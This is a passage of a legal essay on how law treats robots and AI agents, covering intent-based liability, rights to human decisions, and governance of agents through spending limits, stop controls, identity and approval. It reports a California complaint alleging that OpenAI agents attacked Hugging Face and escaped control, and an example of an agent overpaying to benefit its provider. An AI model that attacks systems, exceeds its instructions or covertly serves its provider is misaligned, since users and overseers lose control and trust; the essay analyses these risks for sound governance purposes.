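Equal treatment works less well for permits, because one software fault can affect a whole fleet. It works even less well for robocalls, because a neutral rule would either let a program call a million strangers without consent or require a salesperson to get consent before calling even one person.

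Craig (2022), in *The Relational Robot*, objects that Abbott's neutrality relies on a false equivalence between people and robots. She would ask whether a rule serves the law's purpose consistently, even if that means treating the two differently. The consent rule for robocalls passes that test because its purpose is to protect people from unwanted calls. Abbott could also accept the rule, as a justified exception. They differ mainly in that Abbott's default requires anyone who wants a special rule to justify it. That seems a useful discipline for legislators, as long as the volume of machine activity counts as a justification.

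### Ayres and Balkin on agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the fact that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, a difference that Abbott's default could obscure. Some kinds of liability depend on intent, so a company could escape them by giving a job to an AI program instead of a person.

They propose two remedies. First, courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program should be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Where the law already holds people to a higher standard, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, the same standard should apply when they use a machine.

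Ayres and Balkin defend a stricter defamation rule for chatbots than for human speakers. A newspaper that defames a public figure is liable only if it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. A developer whose chatbot falsely accuses a public figure of a crime would be liable if it had designed the chatbot carelessly. The two argue that the law protects careless people because fear of liability might deter them from speaking freely, and a program has no such fear. Their argument doesn't fully address the risk that developers, who do fear liability, might make their programs refuse to discuss public figures at all.

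California's bot laws strongly support them. Prosecutors appear never to have used the law that requires proof of intent, and the newer laws use an objective test instead.

The standard is harder to apply to *Quoine*, because the answer depends on when the court applies it. B2C2's fallback price was a sensible precaution when its director programmed it, but an obvious mistake by the time of the trades. Ayres and Balkin would hold people responsible for maintaining a program as well as designing it, which favours looking at both moments. Unlike the majority's test, looking at both would also give a company a reason to check what its trading system has learned.

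Their premise may not last. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. If a system had learned to exploit other traders' errors, these factors could help a court find intention without having to find a guilty programmer. The court would still need a rule that attributes the intention to the company.

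Neither approach does much for the loan applicant. Nobody needs to have been careless for her to want a hearing.

### Dickinson's warning about special rules

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) would leave most of these problems to general law on negligence, fraud, contract and defective products. For example, if an automated car swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there, a court could presume carelessness and make the company disprove it. He accepts that the law must sometimes change, but thinks changes should be rare, modest and general.

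Dickinson uses lift regulation as a cautionary example. Courts first dealt with lift accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislators then added detailed rules that now look absurd. Many states barred people under 18 from operating a lift that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, which is just over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson argues that such rules go out of date, regulate one method while leaving nearly identical conduct alone, and favour established companies that can shape them and afford to comply.

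The autodialler fits the first two complaints almost perfectly. The European ticket rules, which apply only to automated buying, fit the second.

The evidence is mixed on whether these laws favor established companies. California requires more test miles from a newcomer than from a driverless car company that already has a permit and wants to add an area, but that advantage is small compared with the cost of developing the car. Small trading firms have stronger grounds to complain about EU law, which requires annual reports and separate monitoring staff.

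Other cases count against him. Under general traffic law, San Bruno's officers had nobody to ticket, and they couldn't issue even a notice until California passed a new statute. The American contract statute of 1999 is specific to electronic dealings and still works for most AI agents. Some lift laws also required protections that are still sensible, such as the safety clutches and automatic doors that Dickinson mentions. A hard limit on the size of a trading order is more like a safety clutch than like Minnesota's licences.

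His warning is therefore most useful as advice on how to write special rules. The ones that aged badly described a machine's parts or its operator, while the better ones described a danger and left companies some choice about how to prevent it.

### Whether people need a right to a human decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) makes the most thorough case against the idea behind Article 22. Huq writes mainly about government decisions and concludes that neither accuracy, participation, reasoned and individual treatment, nor wider social effects could justify such a right.

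Huq argues that people who override a good algorithm often make its results less accurate. He cites studies of probation officers who changed risk scores. He also cites the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

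Huq also addresses the sympathetic case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official corrected the error. Huq replies that a right of appeal would also attract undeserving applicants, and that wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than merit is. Every mistaken reversal does harm, such as giving a home to the wrong family.

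Huq also does not accept that human decisions are more dignified. An overworked official who judges a welfare claimant in a few minutes may humiliate her more than a program would. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that meets proper standards of data and performance and respects due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and adds that people already like some automated services, such as eBay's system for settling disputes.

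Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024) goes further and proposes duties to automate where machines do better. She notes that aircraft flying only 1,000 feet above or below one another must already use autopilot. Waymo's safety record on city streets gives her argument some support, but the freeway ban shows why such a duty would have to be limited to conditions in which the machine has been shown to perform well.

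Defenders of the right care more about the person's standing than about error rates. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, sees a new human right emerging from concerns about dignity, accountability and people's inability to take part in decisions about themselves. He finds versions of it in European, African and Chinese law, in the form of a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so evidence of human error doesn't settle whether to automate them.

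Lévesque argues in *Analog Privilege* that richer people can often avoid automated systems. A family that pays for private therapy stays out of the public records that child-welfare software searches for signs of risk. Huq's observation that better-off people are more likely to appeal could therefore support the opposite conclusion. If they can already reach a person, a legal right may be the only way for anyone else to do so.

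The hiring and mammography experiments support Huq's doubts about human reviewers, while the Allegheny hotline shows that reviewers can improve decisions when they have information the software lacks. The loan applicant's old debt is an example of such information. A lender's system could be well calibrated across 100,000 applicants and still be wrong about her. She couldn't tell from one refusal whether it was well calibrated, and the Uber drivers were in the same position.

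These examples support a right to challenge a decision more than a right to have a human make it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a right of challenge modelled on due process, alongside regulation of whole systems. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the existing right to a human decision has failed in every respect, and recommends involving people before, after and "above the loop" instead of relying on someone inside it.

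A right of challenge may also be easier to enforce. The Amsterdam court had to work out how much influence Uber's employees really had, whereas the regulator could establish that the Hamburg company had broken the law by looking at what it had told customers who asked why it had refused them.

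## What these laws imply for AI agents that act for people and companies

AI agents already browse, send email and buy things through their users' accounts. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram. It can compile research or handle customers' enquiries, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. In one afternoon, an agent like this can do things that five different laws cover, and legislators wrote most of those laws without such an agent in mind.

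### One agent, five errands

Suppose the owner of a small bakery in San Francisco has given an agent access to her phone, email, browser, business card and brokerage account.

She first asks the agent to find customers for wedding cakes. It calls an engaged couple on a mobile number she got from a florist. Because the agent speaks in an artificial voice, the call needs the couple's prior consent, and without that consent they can claim $500. The bakery is the obvious defendant, but the couple could also argue that the company running the agent made the call. The telephone rules would not apply to an email with the same offer.

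Next she wants four concert tickets for her staff. The agent risks violating the BOTS Act only if it evades the purchase limit or solves a puzzle meant to screen out programs. The ticket site may also ban agents in its terms. After the appeal in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the site would probably have to treat her, not the agent's developer, as its user, and it could close her account.

She then tells the agent to put $2,000 into a company whose shares cost $25. The agent enters 2,000 as the number of shares, much as Citigroup's trader did, and creates a $50,000 order. Her broker must block orders that exceed her credit or look like mistakes, but if she has $50,000 in the account, this one may look ordinary. The market access rule doesn't require her or the developer to check that the order is the one she wanted. The EU's rules on trading algorithms wouldn't require this either, because they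 impose duties on trading firms, not private customers.

The bakery also needs flour for next month, but the agent negotiates with a mill's sales software and agrees to buy a tonne a month for two years. American contract law treats the deal as the owner's. Her right to undo a mistaken order doesn't cover errors by her agent, so she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. She would probably lose if a tonne a month is a normal order and nobody at the mill knew she wanted less.

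Finally, the agent reads 60 applications for a job at the counter, misreads one man's CV and emails him a rejection. California's rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, and a small bakery is probably below them. He may have no right to an explanation or a human review, although discrimination law still protects him. He would have much stronger rights against a bakery in Paris, because Article 22 of the GDPR has no exemption for small employers. The Paris bakery would also struggle to show that it needed to automate the rejection when it had only 60 applications.

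The applicant might have a claim against the software company. Blycha and colleagues note that in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company supplying screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, a legal person, not its software.

How strictly the law regulates each of the agent's tasks depends little on how much the bakery could lose. The law sets a fixed amount owed for a single unwanted call, but it gives no special protection for the flour contract, which could ruin the business. The developer could correct the agent's faults for every customer at once, but none of these American rules clearly requires the developer to do so.

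### Hard limits and a stop control

Trading law has the most useful precedent for the share order and the flour contract. For an agent, the equivalent of RTS 6's pre-trade controls is a check outside the AI model that can block an action regardless of the model's output.

IMDA prefers controls of this kind to written instructions, so an organisation should make a forbidden tool unavailable to an agent rather than tell the agent not to use it. South and colleagues apply the same idea to spending. They would have the booking service store the user's card and enforce her spending limit. If she typed her card number and budget into a prompt instead, keeping to the budget would depend on the model's reliability and on nobody tricking it.

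Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A $20 limit per purchase would have prevented this, but stopping a series of fifty smaller purchases would require a limit on total spending.

The bakery owner might set these limits, which are invented for the example:

| Errand | The agent may do alone | It must ask her first | The system blocks |
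|---|---|---|---|
| Sales calls | Call customers who have agreed to AI calls | Call a business that advertises its number | Calls to any other mobile |
| Tickets | Spend up to $400 | Spend up to $800 | A second account with the same seller |
| Shares | Look up prices | Buy up to $2,000 a month | Anything larger |
| Supplies | Spend up to $500 a month | Sign a contract worth up to $5,000 | Anything larger |
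| Job applications | Sort and summarise them | Send a rejection | Deleting an application |

These limits would block the $50,000 share order, and also the flour contract if it were worth more than $5,000. But the agent could still ask to buy $2,000 of shares in a company with a similar name, and she might not notice the difference.

Dayos, a company that automates office work and appears in IMDA's framework, uses similar categories for its own IT requests. It considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

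A stop control is harder to design for an agent than for a trading program. A kill function only has to cancel orders, but the bakery's agent may have an offer in the mill's inbox, tickets in an online basket and a second agent comparing prices for it. Stopping it properly means withdrawing its access to every account, cancelling whatever is still pending and stopping any agents it has started. Even this can't undo completed actions, such as sending a rejection that the applicant has already read.

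IMDA advises organisations to prepare a way to take malfunctioning agents offline. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for American developers, including shutting down unwanted activity, keeping evidence and notifying the government.

A stop control also doesn't help until somebody notices the problem. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Most bakery owners watch their software less closely than an AI company does, so an agent for ordinary users should probably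 pause automatically when it reaches a limit.

### Identification and records

The mill needs to know whether the agent really acts for the bakery. IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. It also recommends that the organisation tie that identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person.

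In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. It started a programme on agent standards in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). It has asked for views from finance, health care and education, and its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In October it was still publishing design principles, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Legislators who want to require identification will need more settled standards to refer to.

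Identification doesn't have to reveal the principal's name to everyone. A mill has good reason to know who is buying two years' flour, but a clinic has no such reason to know who is asking the price of a test. An identity provider could confirm that a real person is behind the agent and disclose the name only if a court ordered it to. This would address much of the European Commission's concern about accountability without making people give up anonymity for minor enquiries.

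Records would help the owner as much as anyone who sued her. To show that she asked for $2,000 of shares, she needs a record of her instruction, the agent's order and any approval she gave. The record is better evidence if the broker can check that neither she nor the developer has altered it. South and colleagues include this kind of check in what they call auditability.

An agent's log is much more intrusive than a trading firm's order records because it would contain job applications, bank details and other people's emails. It would probably be better for the user or provider to keep the log for a limited time and produce the relevant part in a dispute than to give officials routine access.

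### Human approval

IMDA recommends that a person approve actions that are risky or hard to reverse, such as making payments, deleting data or sending messages. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Each approval request should be short and state the risk clearly.

A requirement to click "approve" isn't enough, because people often accept a machine's wrong suggestions. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. Response times would show, for example, that an owner who approves 40 requests a day in two seconds each isn't reviewing them.

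Her approval is a better safeguard for some errands than for others. She knows how much flour she uses and what the job at the counter involves, so she has her own basis for disagreeing with the agent. She probably doesn't know whether the couple's consent meets the legal standard, so a hard limit on phone calls would protect her better than her own judgment.

### A company that answers for the agent

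Lawmakers could go further by adapting Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles to AI agents. A company would need official authorisation before offering an agent for certain work, and would accept responsibility for how the agent performed. Regulators could ask for a safety case and later restrict the agent if it behaved badly.

This requirement is more plausible for a few functions in which a fault could harm many people quickly, such as trading with customers' savings, than for everything an agent does. Applying it to everything would be absurd, since that would come close to licensing the use of a computer. If it applied only to those few functions, the regulator could suspend an agent's trading and still let it do other work, such as ordering flour.

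Where no licence is required, the state usually has to act after the harm, under general law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on state unfair competition and nuisance laws. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking an injunction and civil penalties, but it must persuade a court first. By contrast, California's DMV could restrict Waymo's permits within days of the incidents on the state's freeways.

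### AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted by itself

California also bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The definition of AI covers any machine-based system, whatever its degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments, so it clearly includes the bakery's agent.

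A defendant may still raise any other defence and present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether another person or entity was partly at fault. These exceptions address a concern of the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which feared that the bill would keep out all evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified that it would not.

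The bill addressed a possible defence more than an existing problem. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant that had succeeded with this defence, and gave Air Canada as an example of one that had tried it. CITED, a group that supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

Suppose the bakery's agent checks the mill's prices so often that it knocks the mill's website offline for a day, and the mill sues the owner and the developer for negligence. Neither can use the defense that the agent acted by itself. The owner can still argue that she had no reason to expect this and that the developer should have limited the number of requests, and the developer can blame her settings. The mill still has to prove that at least one of them was careless, and AB 316 doesn't decide how they should divide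 the damages. It does seem to stop them from assigning a share to the agent, since software is neither a person nor an entity that can be at fault.

The parties will therefore mostly argue about foreseeability. Blycha and colleagues contend that a defendant can't escape liability merely because an agent is unpredictable. Courts generally ask whether somebody could foresee the *kind* of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and published incidents already show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. California makes a similar argument against OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismissing talk of "rogue" AI. If courts agree, their rulings will help injured people more than AB 316 itself.

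AB 316 follows the law's default of treating machines as tools. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) predicts that this default will produce increasingly strained rulings as some systems become more autonomous and human-like, and considers whether the law should treat those systems as persons. Treating the bakery's agent as a person wouldn't help the mill today, because the agent has no money.

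### Where the comparison breaks down

The older laws each cover one activity, but an agent can connect several. Suppose the agent misreads the inventory records, signs the flour contract because of the error, and sells shares to pay the deposit. Neither the broker nor the mill would see anything unusual in its own transaction. IMDA warns that a mistake in one step can grow in later ones, but nobody in this example has a duty to look at the whole sequence.

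Many users are also individuals or tiny businesses. To follow RTS 6, the bakery owner would have to be the trader, the independent risk manager and the senior executive. Even IMDA's guidance, which divides responsibility among executives, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, is written for organisations with people in those jobs. For small users, it would make more sense to require developers, banks and brokers to provide cautious default limits.

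Licensing works for robotaxis partly because one company runs the whole fleet. Nobody can recall an AI model after people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Riedl and Desai point out that a malicious user can choose a model without the training that makes most commercial models refuse harmful requests, though running it often takes suitable hardware and technical skill. Open-source agent platforms make this easier, and IMDA notes that OpenClaw, one such platform, had limited security controls when it launched. Regulators can still put duties on the services that such an agent must deal with, such as a broker, which can reject a $50,000 order without knowing which model produced it.

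The trading cases also show what can happen when programs respond mainly to one another. IMDA gives a more ordinary example, in which one customer service agent offers refunds while another agent at the same company blocks them. It also warns that rival companies' pricing agents might settle on higher prices without being told to collude. Testing the bakery's agent alone wouldn't show how it would behave with the mill's agent.

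Finally, no one sees everything that agents do. The pause that helped end the flash crash of 2010 worked because all trading in the E-mini went through one exchange, but agents' emails, purchases and contracts pass through thousands of separate services. Payment companies might be able to pause agents' spending if they could identify it, but they couldn't stop an agent from sending a rejection or accepting the mill's offer.

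### Four proposals for governing agents

Kolt starts from the problems that arise whenever one person delegates work to another. The agent usually knows more than the principal about what it is doing, has to use discretion, and may not put the principal's interests first. Kolt's example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it must report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

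Kolt doubts that monitoring and penalties will be enough, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support principles such as visibility and liability. Visibility would help most with making sure agents are loyal to their users. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent finds a product at $425 but buys it at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user is happy to have paid less than her $500 limit and never learns about the cheaper offer. A record of every offer the agent found would reveal it.

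Visibility is less useful to the job applicant, because a log could record that the agent read his CV and rejected him, but not necessarily why. Kolt's proposal works best when someone can check the record against a clear standard, such as the lowest price.

Desai and Riedl are less alarmed. They respond to scholars such as Jonathan Zittrain, who has imagined an agent ordering a thousand pizzas, or phoning in a bomb threat to get its user out of a boring class. They use agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask how software engineers could meet it. They don't think the law should treat software like a human agent who responds to rewards and penalties.

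Part of their answer is the application programming interface (API), which defines the requests that one program can send to another. Through its API, a pizzeria could refuse an order for a thousand pizzas or require payment before the kitchen starts cooking. This applies the same principle as the broker's check, and it protects the pizzeria even if the agent is badly designed.

A limit that a shop builds into its API won't affect an agent that uses the ordinary checkout page, and many agents don't need an API. IMDA points out that an agent operating a browser can do almost anything a person can do by clicking and typing. To limit these agents, shops would have to put the limit on the order itself, so the limit would apply to people too.

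Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in the duties of loyalty that human agents owe. They are right that the usual aims of being helpful, honest and harmless don't clearly forbid the $450 purchase. But the provider that would have to do this training may earn a commission from the seller. A legal duty to disclose commissions, or a ban on them, would make the proposal much stronger.

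South and colleagues focus on using digital credentials to prove what an agent is allowed to do. A user could describe the agent's permissions in ordinary language, and software would turn them into precise rules that others could check. The user could also issue separate credentials for work and home, so that a service could stop an agent from using confidential work documents to fill in a personal form.

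The credentials would be particularly useful when agents deal with each other. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent sending claims to an insurer's agent. If neither can verify the other, a criminal could impersonate the hospital and submit false claims, or the insurer might reject real ones out of caution. The bakery and the mill have the same problem on a smaller scale.

According to IMDA, current systems usually have fixed permissions and assume a single user, so they don't easily handle agents that work for several people or create other agents. Developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents. That reason would be weaker if the law limited a site's right to refuse agents that identified themselves and behaved properly.

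Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that in high-stakes settings, especially government, developers should design agents to be loyal to their principals but refuse illegal orders. They note that officials who want to abuse their power now need help from other people, some of whom will refuse, and worry that a workforce of perfectly obedient agents would remove that obstacle.

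They think this is feasible because AI models can now read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so engineers no longer have to translate each rule into code. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on agents, without necessarily giving them the rights of a person.

The proposal is limited to high stakes and to core laws such as criminal and constitutional law, and the bakery example shows why. Courts haven't settled exactly which calls by conversational AI need consent, or whether solving a puzzle to buy four tickets breaks the BOTS Act. An agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be nearly useless, but if it resolved every doubt in its user's favour, it would hardly be following the law. It is much easier to say that an agent shouldn't forge the mill's signature or hack its server.

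A duty on the agent also leaves open who pays if the agent breaks it. The most workable version would treat the duty as a standard that the agent's supplier must meet. Before buying an agent, a government department could test whether it refuses plainly illegal orders, and a court could treat a failure to train for such refusals as evidence of carelessness. Neither measure would stop someone from downloading a model and training the refusals out, but that person would still be liable for what the agent did on their instructions.
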